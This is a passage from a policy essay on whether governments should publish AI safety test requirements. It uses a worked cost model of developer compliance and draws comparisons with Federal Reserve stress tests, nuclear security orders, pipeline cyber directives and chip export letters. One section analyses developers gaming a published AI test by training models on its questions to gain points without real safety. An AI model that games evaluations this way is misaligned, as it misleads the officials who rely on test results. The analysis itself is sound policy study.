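Instead, the government has been publishing less. De Mooy notes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, to stop issuing public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the directive came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern could justify cutting dangerous details from a report, but hardly withholding every report. Associated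 Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts the centre's silence with car crash tests, whose data the government shares with the public. A carmaker that designs for a published crash test usually has to make the car safer in that kind of crash, whereas a model that memorises answers gains no real skill. This is a reason to hide an AI test's questions, but not its results.

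Outside experts can scrutinise a test without making it public. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, so they could check the NSA's work without exposing the test. The review would take longer and cost more. These centres also work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may be more reluctant to criticise the test than a researcher with no government contract to lose.

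## How secrecy changes what developers do

Secrecy can also raise or lower the amount developers spend on safety. A developer that doesn't know the pass mark might build in a wide margin to be sure of passing, or it might decide that trying isn't worth the money. A small calculation shows how the choice depends on what the developer would lose by failing.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can measure its own safeguards and finds that they score 60. The government requires a score somewhere between 60 and 100, and the developer thinks every value in that range is equally likely. Each extra point costs $1 million. If the model falls short by any amount, the developer loses a fixed sum through delay. It wants to minimize its total expected cost.

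Suppose a delay would cost a developer $80 million. If the government publishes the requirement, the developer adds exactly the points it lacks, because even adding 40 points costs less than a delay. The gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 points, so on average the developer adds 20 points and spends $20 million.

If the requirement is secret, the developer has to choose a number of points, x, without knowing the gap. It passes with probability x/40, so its expected cost in millions of dollars is:

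x + 80 × (1 − x/40) = 80 − x

Each point costs $1 million and reduces the expected loss from delay by $2 million (one-fortieth of $80 million), so the developer adds all 40 points and spends $40 million.

If a developer would lose only $20 million from a delay and can read the requirement, it closes any gap of 20 points or less and otherwise accepts the delay. The gap is that small half the time, and the gaps it closes average 10 points, so it adds 5 points on average across all cases. It expects to spend $5 million on safeguards and lose $10 million through delay, for a total of $15 million.

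If the requirement is secret, this developer's expected cost is:

x + 20 × (1 − x/40) = 20 + x/2

Now each point costs $1 million and saves only $0.5 million. The developer adds nothing and expects to lose the full $20 million.

| Loss from delay | Requirement | Average points added | Expected cost | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80 million | Published | 20 | $20 million | 100% |
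| $80 million | Secret | 40 | $40 million | 100% |
| $20 million | Published | 5 | $15 million | 50% |
| $20 million | Secret | 0 | $20 million | 0% |

When the requirement is secret, a developer can be sure of meeting it only by covering the whole range of possible requirements, which costs $40 million. A developer that would lose more than that by falling short pays for the whole range, while one that would lose less gives up, even though the requirement might be only three points away and cost $3 million to meet. Publication lets both developers compare their loss with the cost of closing the actual gap, and it is cheaper for both.

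The developer with more to lose ends up with models that are 20 points safer on average under secrecy. This overcompliance benefits the public if officials set the requirement too low, but if they set it at the right level, the burden of the extra safety outweighs its benefit.

Officials also face a mix of developers. If a fraction p would lose $80 million and the rest $20 million, secrecy adds 40p points on average and publication adds 5 + 15p, so secrecy adds more when p is above one-fifth. But the average may be the wrong measure, because an attacker can choose the least protected model, which under secrecy has not improved at all.

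OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 fits the pattern of a company with a lot to lose, but it is weak evidence because limiting a model's release is not the same as strengthening its safeguards.

### When developers can game the test

The example so far assumes that every point on the test reflects real safety. Suppose instead that officials publish the test questions as well as the required score, and that a developer can earn half the points it still needs by training for those questions. This training costs nothing and makes the model no safer.

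The developer facing an $80 million loss still closes every gap, but on average only 10 of the 20 points it adds are real. Under secrecy it would add 40 real points, so the advantage of secrecy grows from 20 points to 30.

The other developer adds 10 real points on average when it can game the test, compared with 5 when it can't and none under secrecy. Gaming lowers the cost of closing even a 40-point gap to $20 million, which is no more than the delay would cost, so the developer always complies instead of sometimes giving up.

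This result depends on the share of points that a developer can fake. If that share is nine-tenths, both developers add only 2 real points on average. The result also depends on faking points taking no effort. If faking takes as much effort as real work and supplies half the points, the developer with more to lose adds 10 real points on average and the other adds 2.5.

Gaming misleads officials even when it raises average safety. Suppose the requirement is 100 and a developer's safeguards are worth 60. If the requirement is published and the developer closes half the gap with real improvements and fakes the rest, its safeguards are worth 80, but officials clear its model as if they were worth 100. If the requirement is secret and the developer gives up on meeting it, the model fails at 60, and officials at least know the true level of its safeguards.

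### What the example leaves out

The weakest assumption is that every point costs the same. In practice, the first improvements are often easy and the last ones very expensive. Suppose instead that x points cost (x²/40) million dollars, so that 40 points still cost $40 million in total. Under secrecy, the developer with $20 million at stake now adds 10 points, the same as its average under publication. The developer with $80 million at stake still adds 40 points under secrecy and an average of 20 under publication.

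The finding that some developers give up entirely therefore depends on the cost assumption, but firms with a lot to lose overcomply under either assumption. The developer with less at stake still does worse under secrecy, because its 10 points are a guess. It passes 25% of the time, compared with about 71% when it knows the requirement and can save its money when the gap is too wide.

The example also allows only one attempt. A real developer that fails can add safeguards and try again, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier in June. Retrying makes failure less damaging, and the developer learns something about the pass mark from each result. After several reviews, a company may be able to predict a requirement fairly well even though it is still officially secret. The leading developers have also read the federal framework, so their situation is closer to the published case than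 that of their smaller rivals, although the benchmark itself is classified.

Some developers can drop the risky capability, release the model in fewer countries or, in a voluntary scheme, decline the review, instead of paying to comply or risking failure. A company that must launch by a certain date to secure its next funding round may also fear a delay more than the delay's average cost suggests, and so overcomply even when the expected loss is well below $40 million.

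Finally, the example assumes that the score measures danger correctly. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, a study of bank regulation, Kupiec argues that confidential models prevent outsiders from verifying the models' performance. He uses data from the 2008 financial crisis to show how inaccurate and opaque tests could misallocate banks' resources at great cost. If the government's AI test is similarly inaccurate, a developer that overcomplies may be spending $40 million on the wrong safeguards.

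### Speed traps and exams

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear studies whether officials should announce what they will check when they can't check everything. He uses police on a road as a metaphor for high-stakes exams.

Suppose a road is 100 miles long and the police can watch 10 miles of it. Speeding is worth $2 a mile to a driver, and the fine for speeding on a watched mile is $50. If the police keep their locations secret, each mile carries a 10% chance of a $50 fine. That expected cost of $5 is more than the $2 benefit, so the driver obeys the limit everywhere. If the police announce their locations, the driver obeys on the 10 watched miles and speeds on the other 90.

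With a fine of $10, the expected cost of speeding under secrecy falls to $1 a mile, less than the $2 benefit, so the driver speeds everywhere. Announcing the locations now helps, because the driver faces a certain $10 fine on the 10 watched miles and obeys the limit there.

An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004), gives the general rule that police should keep their locations secret when officers are abundant or the fine is high relative to the benefit from speeding. Otherwise, the incentive is too weak when spread over everything, and officials do better to concentrate it by disclosing where they will enforce. Similarly, schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the exam will cover, since they might otherwise learn nothing. They should tell more advanced students less about the exam, so that those students study the whole subject.

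Lazear's rule and the worked example lead to the same advice for similar reasons. Lazear's police hide which miles they will check, while the officials in the example hide how high the pass mark is. Officials testing an AI model could hide both which tests they will run and the pass mark. If a developer knows that officials will test only whether its model can help attack company networks, it may neglect the model's ability to help attack power stations. If officials can test many kinds of attack and failing has serious consequences, keeping the selection secret gives the developer a reason to work on all of them.

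Lazear's advice for schools, applied to AI, would mean giving detailed requirements to developers that find safety work expensive and less detail to the leading companies. The federal framework is closer to the opposite, since the leaders know its terms and many smaller companies don't.

Lazear's driver is an imperfect analogy for a regulated company, because the driver chooses only between obeying and speeding, and keeps driving either way. A company can also respond to an uncertain rule by abandoning a useful activity.

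### The theory of hidden bank tests

That response is central to *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams 2023, *Journal of Finance*). A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The regulator makes the estimate with statistical models, and Leitner and Williams ask whether banks should be allowed to see those models.

Banks that know a regulator's models can game them by choosing assets whose risks the models underestimate. But if the models are secret, a bank may avoid an investment that would benefit society, for fear that a poor result under the hidden model would make it fail the regulator's test. Secrecy therefore prevents some bad investments and some good ones, and the best policy depends on which effect is larger.

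The regulator could keep the models secret and make the test easier, so that banks are less afraid of failing. Leitner and Williams show that this can solve the underinvestment problem, and the worked example roughly shows how. Suppose officials announce that the secret requirement is no higher than 75. That leaves only 15 possible points to cover, and each one saves the developer with $20 million at stake about $1.33 million in expected delay, so that developer adds all 15 instead of giving up. But the developer with $80 million at stake also adds 15, instead of 40.

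Leitner and Williams find that an easier test isn't always enough and that some disclosure may still be best, for instance if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital wouldn't do much harm. In some conditions the regulator should use a cutoff rule, which roughly means treating cases on either side of a line differently, so that banks learn something about the model without learning all of it.

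The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the system that ran the secret tests, issued an earlier version as a working paper in 2017. In it, Leitner and Williams find that a regulator that can choose the pass mark should not keep its stress-test model secret if it is sufficiently uncertain about what the banks are like. This challenges the conventional wisdom that regulators should keep these models secret to prevent gaming. Secrecy can also be wrong when failing a bank does significant harm to society, both for banks that would suffer a great deal from failing the test and for those that would suffer very little.

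This resembles the worked example, in which secrecy made one developer overspend and the other give up. The uncertainty about banks also applies to AI developers, since officials who don't know how much each one would lose from a delay can't tell whether a secret requirement will make the industry more or less careful.

A useful capability that an AI developer removes or blocks is like a useful loan that a bank never makes. Five senators warned about this kind of overcorrection in August. An economist who counted only safety points would miss the loss.

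All of these results are theoretical. They identify the conditions that matter, but not whether a real industry meets them.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The closest real test comes from the US Federal Reserve, the central bank, which supervises large American banks. Congress required annual stress tests of these banks after the financial crisis of 2007–09. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve's proposal to disclose more about the tests, explains that they combine 21 models to project each bank's revenues and losses over nine quarters of a severe recession.

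Since 2020 the result has helped set how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors do. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends to the projected fall in the bank's main capital ratio, and the total is the stress capital buffer. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% and its dividends equal 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%. For a bank with $500 billion of assets, weighted for risk, a model that projected one more percentage point of loss would add $5 billion to the requirement.

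Banks knew the hypothetical recession used in the stress tests, but not how the Fed would calculate their losses in it. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) reports that until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its models. In 2019 it began to disclose some equations and important variables, and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still didn't reveal the models in full. The Fed wanted to improve public understanding while keeping its ability to test banks independently (Federal Reserve, 2019).

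The banks complained that their capital requirements moved unpredictably from year to year. The plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit blamed this volatility on the Fed's opaque models (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed. In remarks quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of a bankers' association that joined the suit, she criticised "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful appeal. She was disappointed that the Board had acted only because of a lawsuit.

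In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress test models every year and invite comments on any material change. With the proposal, it released the models' equations, variables and coefficients and explained its choices. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expected the changes to build confidence in the test's fairness and to improve the models through feedback. The Fed also wanted banks to know how much capital a new line of business would require, so they could plan better and perhaps lend more.

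Michael Barr, the only governor to dissent, made the case for secrecy in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expects banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They could also make their balance sheets look safer for the test, or buy temporary protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. If many banks moved into the same assets, they could endanger the whole financial system. Banks might also stop investing in their own risk models and manage their business to suit the Fed's, so everyone would miss the same risks.

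Barr also predicted that, as the tests became more routine, banks would reduce the capital they voluntarily hold above the requirement. That extra capital is the overcompliance from the worked example. Barr and the Fed's majority seem to agree that banks hold more capital when they can't predict the test. Barr sees the extra capital as protection in a crisis, while the majority hopes that better planning will free banks to lend more. As with the safety points, the value of the extra capital depends on whether the official requirement is high enough without it.

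The Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but, according to Barr, didn't try to estimate by how much. He also objected that the Fed couldn't make the models secret again if disclosure turned out to be a mistake. That is a strong argument for measuring the risk before publishing, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

His warning that public comment would slow the tests gained some support within months. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public feedback. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented again because the buffers were out of date. Bowman replied, in effect, that waiting would let the Fed correct deficiencies in its models. The Fed still ran a test that year, mostly with the 2025 models, and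 all 32 banks stayed above their minimum requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed in June that the results would not change how much capital the banks had to hold.

The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Two new provisions came from public comments (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*).

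According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, the Fed will start averaging each bank's two most recent stress-test results in 2028, so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the worse result will count. This may make the test harder to game, because a trade that protects a bank against one shock could lose money in the other.

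The Fed expects the changes to reduce year-to-year volatility in capital requirements by about 50%, without materially changing the total. If a bank's results varied independently from one year to the next, averaging two years' results would halve the typical annual change, even if the models stayed secret. So the Fed's figure doesn't show that publishing the models made requirements more stable. Publication helps a bank see a change coming and work out what caused it.

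No one yet knows how much gaming there will be. The 2027 test will be the first to set requirements with models that banks have been able to study and comment on. Its results will be hard to interpret because the Fed changed the models as it published them, so a fall in banks' projected losses could come from gaming or from easier models. Barr calculates that if the Fed had used its new credit, market and operational-risk models in 2024 or 2025, they would have projected about $115 billion more capital after the test's hypothetical recession than the old ones did. The Fed argued that changes to its revenue model would largely offset this.

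The capital that banks hold above the requirement may be more informative, because banks report it publicly and Barr expects it to fall. A fall would support his prediction about overcompliance, though not necessarily his view that banks would be less safe. The evidence would also be only a rough guide to AI. Extra capital can absorb any kind of loss, including one not covered by the Fed's models, whereas an AI safeguard built to satisfy a particular test may do nothing against an attack not included in the test.

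## How secret orders became published rules in three industries

The Federal Reserve disclosed its stress-test models after banks sued. American regulators of nuclear power, pipelines and chip exports also moved from confidential requirements to published ones, mostly without court pressure. Each of these three cases began with an emergency and an order that took effect almost at once. The chip regulator published a general rule after six weeks and the nuclear regulator after seven years, while the pipeline regulator had still not finished one after five years. In all three industries, some of the resulting requirements fit together badly.

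### Nuclear power: the orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants and sets their security requirements. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it sent the plants non-binding advisories, then issued binding orders on 25 February 2002. It announced the next day that the orders went to all 104 commercial plants and partly formalised steps that plants had taken in response to the advisories (NRC, 2002).

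The public part of the order, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses*, is seven pages long. The NRC said in it that the plants had responded adequately to the advisories, but that the threat had lasted longer than expected and it now wanted to make some measures mandatory. The measures are in an attachment that the NRC withheld as Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive details of nuclear security. The public could read whom the order bound, roughly why, and what would end it, but not what the plants had to do.

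The plants had to start immediately and finish by 31 August 2002. Within 20 days, each had to send the NRC a schedule and identify any measure that it could not carry out, did not need, or thought would make the plant less safe to operate. A senior NRC official could relax the terms for good cause. A plant could also request a hearing and ask the presiding officer to suspend the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Others harmed by the order could request a hearing too, but a plant's neighbour would have had to contest measures he couldn't read. No one has reported a comparable procedure for Anthropic's June letter.

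NRC officials briefed an industry working group on the planned order four days before they issued it, according to the agency's *Summary of Closed Meeting on February 21, 2002 to Discuss Reactor Safeguards* (2002). Afterwards the Nuclear Energy Institute, the plants' trade association, drafted guidance on acceptable ways to comply. One aim of the guidance was a common understanding of the measures, according to the NRC's *Review of Revised Industry Guidance Related to Interim Safeguards*. Every plant had the confidential text, so the need for guidance suggests that the text alone did not make clear what would satisfy the regulator.

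On 23 May 2002 the NRC sent separate orders to reactors that were being decommissioned, as its *Issuance of Orders Modifying Security Requirements* (2002) records. On 10 October it issued the first of a series of orders on shipments of spent fuel. In January 2003 it ordered tighter vetting of people who could enter operating plants. On 29 April it issued orders on guards' training, fitness for duty, and the design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat.

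These orders applied to the whole industry, but the NRC carried them out plant by plant. Each plant rewrote its plans for physical security, training and emergencies to suit its site. The NRC finished approving the plans on 29 October 2004, 18 months after the April orders.

### Nuclear power: the rules

The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), published on 19 March, turned the April 2003 order on attackers into a general rule. The published description is broad. It includes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but it doesn't give the number of attackers.

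The NRC turned most of the other requirements into a general rule on 27 March 2009 with *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), seven years and a month after the first order. It had told the plants from the start that the orders were interim and that it would review its whole security programme. It proposed the rule in October 2006, received 48 comment letters, held three public meetings and published a supplementary proposal in 2008. Existing plants had until 31 March 2010 to comply.

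During the interval, the NRC inspected the plants, reviewed their plans and staged mock attacks, and it added several requirements as a result. One was a full cybersecurity programme, far more demanding than the few measures in the 2002 order. Some commenters complained that the NRC was codifying an inadequate status quo, while others thought it had no basis for going beyond the orders. The NRC replied that the orders reflected what it knew in 2002 and 2003, before any of these inspections and exercises.

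Publication also let outsiders influence the requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a local campaign group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, had petitioned the NRC to make each plant check whether changes there would weaken its protection against sabotage. The NRC adopted a version of this, requiring plants to manage the risks that security measures posed to safe operation and vice versa. It rejected another petition for an armed guard at every outer entrance, reasoning that each site should decide where guards were most useful.

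The most discussed of the withheld measures, called B.5.b after its place in the 2002 order, required plants to prepare for losing a large area to fire or explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that an aircraft crash was one possible cause, and that the NRC relied on such measures when it rejected proposals to make existing plants build external steel barriers. There is good reason to withhold the details, because a detailed account of a plant's emergency equipment might help an attacker decide what to destroy first.

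The NRC published the duty itself in a 2009 rule, which requires plants to have strategies for dealing with the loss of large areas of the plant through fire or explosion, using readily available resources. The draft had put this requirement among the security provisions, but commenters objected that the work did not belong only to a plant's security organisation, so the NRC moved it to the general conditions of a licence. It also exempted plants that had permanently shut down and removed their fuel. Commenters wanted to limit the requirement to attacks and similar security events, but the NRC kept it broad enough to cover other causes, so what had begun as a secret counter-terrorism measure now applied to accidents as well.

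The NRC still disclosed only the types of improvements it had ordered, such as more patrols, additional barriers, vehicle checks further from the plant and stricter background checks.

The change probably mattered most to companies that wanted to build new reactors. The orders bound named plants with existing licences, and the published regulations had barely changed in nearly 30 years. An applicant who relied on those regulations would have had a badly outdated idea of what the NRC expected. The NRC wrote that it wanted the revised rules to offer "longevity and predictability for current and future licensees".

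Even existing plants found parts of the rule hard to meet. In late 2009 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to postpone the deadline for some requirements to 31 December 2010, because 24 sites planned to seek exemptions and nine more were considering it. The institute singled out provisions on physical barriers and detection systems, including some that the NRC had added since the orders. The NRC refused a general postponement in its *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*.

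### Nuclear power: what remained inconsistent

The orders stayed in force after the rule took effect. The NRC withdrew the January 2003 order, the training order and most of the February 2002 order on 28 November 2011, about 20 months after plants had to comply with the rule. During those months, plants had to satisfy both sets of requirements, and their staff had to check one against the other even though the two were similar.

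Three requirements of the 2002 order remained in force because the 2009 rule did not fully cover them. According to the NRC's *Withdrawal of Certain Power Reactor Security Orders Applicable to Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a separate emergency preparedness rule, published on 23 November 2011, covered two of them, the ones on emergency staffing and on when a credible threat requires a formal declaration. The NRC did not withdraw those two until 3 May 2019. The withdrawal letter's sign-off sheet shows that several NRC offices had approved the letter in August and September 2014, and that two of those offices confirmed their approval in April 2019.

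The last requirement, on operator training, was still in force in May 2019, 17 years after the NRC called it interim. The delay may have done little practical harm, but someone reading only the published regulations in 2019 could not have known all of a plant's security duties.

The 2009 rule created a smaller inconsistency. It covered power reactors, so the NRC kept the old provisions on training and contingency plans for research reactors and for sites holding material suitable for weapons. The same appendices now contain both old and new requirements.

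Federal and state governments share the regulation of radioactive materials, which hospitals use to treat cancer and companies use to sterilise equipment. The NRC regulates some users, but most are in "Agreement States", which license them under their own authority. The NRC issued its first orders on materials, such as those to large irradiation facilities in 2003, under its federal responsibility for defence and security, so it could send them to users in every state.

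In November 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission based a wider set of controls on public health and safety, a power that Agreement States share, and ordered only its own licensees to adopt them. The states then imposed equivalent controls through their own orders or licence conditions. Two hospitals with the same machine could therefore owe nearly the same duty to different governments under different documents.

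The NRC published a general rule, 10 CFR Part 37, on 19 March 2013, nearly ten years after the irradiator orders. The NRC's own licensees had to comply by March 2014, but Agreement States had until March 2016 to adopt compatible requirements. So for up to two years, one hospital might follow the new federal rule while another across a state line still followed the older conditions.

In July 2011 an NRC task force reviewing the Fukushima disaster called the agency's whole approach "a patchwork of regulatory requirements and other safety initiatives". These had been added over decades, each in response to a particular problem. Some were binding and regularly inspected. Others, including the guidelines for managing a reactor meltdown, were voluntary industry initiatives, and plants had not maintained them all to the same standard. B.5.b was part of this patchwork, but the task force was not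 mainly criticising secrecy, as public requirements had accumulated in the same way.

The task force recommended a more coherent framework, which the commissioners later declined to create. Instead the NRC issued another order, in March 2012, requiring plants to prepare for natural disasters worse than those they were designed for. This time the text was public. Officials had less reason for secrecy, because publishing a plant's defences against an earthquake does not make them less effective. The NRC also accepted much of the industry's proposed approach, known as FLEX, and made the order less prescriptive than its staff had first envisaged.

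The 2012 order overlapped with B.5.b, because both required plants to cope after losing equipment. The NRC combined the two in a rule in 2019. The rule set 9 September 2022 as the end date for the 2012 order, apparently because the NRC had learned from the earlier orders it had left in place.

### Pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), better known for airport screening, also oversees pipeline security. Before 2021 it offered pipeline companies voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that TSA did not track how many companies followed them. In May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For about a week, the attack shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline serving the East Coast.

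The TSA can issue a security directive without public comment if its administrator decides that transport security requires immediate action. A directive expires after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board consists of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials or their delegates. This check is internal to the executive branch, and it is fairly weak because the board's chairman in 2021 and 2022 was the deputy head of the TSA's parent department. Still, other departments had to review the directive, which the law does not require for a Commerce Department letter.

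The TSA issued the first directive, *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01*, on 26 May 2021, within three weeks of the attack. Its full text is available. The directive required operators to report cyber incidents to the cyber-defence agency CISA, to appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and to assess their own weaknesses.

A second directive followed on 19 July. It required specific technical defences, a plan for responding to an attack, and an annual review of each network's design by an outside party. The TSA withheld the text as Sensitive Security Information, so the public had only an outline in the notice of the directive's ratification that September. The TSA withholds its directives by default, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022), but the administrator can decide to publish one, as he did for two railway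 directives in December 2021.

The directives covered only operators the TSA had designated as critical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022), a law firm's analysis, puts the number at about 100 facilities. The rest remained under the voluntary guidelines.

Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022) reports that one of operators' main complaints about the second directive was that they could not freely share it with their contractors and vendors. Pipeline companies often rely on these firms to install and maintain their control systems, so a contractor might have to propose work without having read the requirement it was meant to satisfy.

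They also found it too prescriptive. It called for measures such as multi-factor authentication (confirming a user's identity in more than one way), which much of the equipment built into pipelines could not support. Duo's *TSA Updates Security Requirements For Pipeline Operators* describes the complaint that officials had applied office computing practices to operational technology, the systems that control valves, pumps and other machinery.

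A public comment period would probably have shown the TSA that its July directive required something impossible. The agency had skipped formal consultation, so publishing the directive on the day it was issued would not have prevented the mistake. But consultation takes months, and officials had just seen one attack interrupt much of a region's fuel supply.

The TSA loosened the directive on 17 December 2021 after hearing from the industry, but kept the amended version confidential too. It issued a more thorough revision on 21 July 2022, just over a year after the original. TSA (2022) described this revision as performance-based: it set the results operators had to achieve and let them choose the methods. The TSA published the text of the revision, which took effect on 27 July.

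Under the revised approach, each operator writes an implementation plan and submits it to the TSA for approval. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a security company's summary of a later version, lists what the plan must cover, including how the operator will identify critical systems, separate networks, control access and monitor for intruders. Most of the detail that would help an attacker is now in the operators' plans rather than the directive, which probably made publication easier. But an operator with an unusual system may not know whether its methods are good enough until the TSA reviews them.

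As of June 2026, the TSA had not turned the directives into a standing rule. It asked for early comments in 2022 and published a proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, on 7 November 2024. The proposal covers about 293 operators: 115 pipelines, 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and transit agencies, and 71 bus companies. The comment period closed on 5 February 2025. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulation could delay or narrow the rule.

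Meanwhile the TSA has kept renewing the directives and has issued more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways since the first two. *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, the 2024 version, mentions a plan to codify the measures permanently but still relies on the power to act "immediately". The next version took effect on 3 May 2025. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026) summarises a January 2026 notice that treats the programme as continuing.

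It's hard to see why a measure in its fifth year still needs emergency powers. But operators are better off in practice than this suggests, because the text has been public since 2022. The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines* reports that one renewal kept all the previous changes and added only minor updates. An operator can reasonably expect next year's directive to resemble this year's, although nothing guarantees it.

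### Pipelines: three ways to report one attack

In December 2021 the TSA made its own directives more consistent by changing the definition of a cyber incident for pipelines to match the one it was using for railways. The remaining differences are between the TSA and two other agencies in the same department.

The Coast Guard's rule, which took effect in July 2025, requires ports, ships and certain waterfront facilities to report an incident "without delay" to the National Response Center. The TSA's proposed rule would give pipeline operators 24 hours to report to CISA. CISA's proposed rule covers about 316,000 organisations and would allow 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that CISA's final version went to the White House budget office for review on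 1 October.

Suppose criminals attack a pipeline terminal at a port and the company pays a ransom two days later. If all three rules applied, the company would have to report the attack to the Coast Guard's centre immediately. The TSA rule would require a report to CISA within a day, and the CISA rule would require one by the third day and another within a day of the payment. The company would also have to check the incident against three definitions, because the Coast Guard declined to adopt CISA's.

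CISA has proposed an exception that could reduce duplication for companies that already send a substantially similar report to another regulator, if CISA and that regulator have a formal agreement. The Congressional Research Service cautions that nobody has established how many facilities would fall under more than one of these rules, and that some of the differences between the rules may suit particular industries.

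### Chip exports

"Is informed" letters often come before broader public restrictions, as Just Security notes. The clearest example began on 26 August 2022, when the government told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. Developers use these chips to train AI models, and officials said they were worried about military use.

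The public found out because American securities law requires listed companies such as Nvidia to tell investors about important events. In a filing on 31 August, Nvidia warned that the requirement could affect about $400 million of expected sales in one quarter. Its rival AMD disclosed that it also faced new restrictions. Three makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, had received letters earlier that year.

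Restrictions reliably become public this way only when the company is listed and the effect is large enough to matter to investors. Even then, the public sees the company's summary of the restriction, not the letter or the government's evidence.

The government adjusted the order for Nvidia within days. It allowed the company to continue exports needed to develop the H100 and to keep fulfilling customer orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. A competitor reading the news could not tell whether it needed a licence or would receive similar terms.

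On 7 October 2022, 42 days after the letter, the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS) issued a general rule covering such chips from any manufacturer, as well as chipmaking equipment. BIS could act this quickly because export controls are exempt from the usual consultation. It invited comments only after issuing the rule.

The rule replaced a description of particular products with two numerical thresholds. A chip was covered if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers being processed. The A100 was covered because it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. Any chip designer could now do this calculation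 before starting work on a new product.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that was legal to export because its data-exchange rate, 400 gigabytes a second, fell below one of the two thresholds. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test and relying on measures of processing power.

The A800 is a weaker argument against publishing thresholds than it looks, because Nvidia could have designed a slower chip using the August letter alone. Nvidia already knew from that letter that future chips would need a licence if they roughly matched the A100 in both processing and data exchange. Keeping the letter confidential hid the threshold from everyone except Nvidia, which had the greatest interest in designing around it.

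BIS kept using letters after it had issued a rule. The October 2023 rule was already public and due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia by letter that the restrictions on its most powerful chips applied immediately.

The 2025 letters did more damage to the predictability the rules had created. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with the 2023 rule. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a licence anyway because of its memory and data-exchange speeds, which the published threshold for processing power did not cover. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and commitments it could no longer use as planned. In July the company said officials had assured it that they would grant licences.

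In May 2025 BIS also sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software. Cadence received notice on 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts. The German company Siemens, which owns a third supplier, faced the same restriction. BIS lifted the requirements on 2 July, during a wider easing of trade tensions between the United States and China. They had lasted less than six weeks and never became a general rule.

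A government may well prefer letters when it expects to negotiate, since it can withdraw them without amending a regulation. If so, a company can't assume that a letter will become a rule. It may have to plan for both a permanent restriction and a quick reversal.

### The three cases compared

| | Nuclear power | Pipelines | Chip exports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from first order to general rule | 7 years and 1 month; just under 4 years for the design basis threat | Proposed after 3 years and 5 months; not final after 5 years | 42 days from the letter to Nvidia |
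| What officials published at first | The order's terms, but not the security measures | The first directive; only an outline of the second | Nothing; companies disclosed the main terms |
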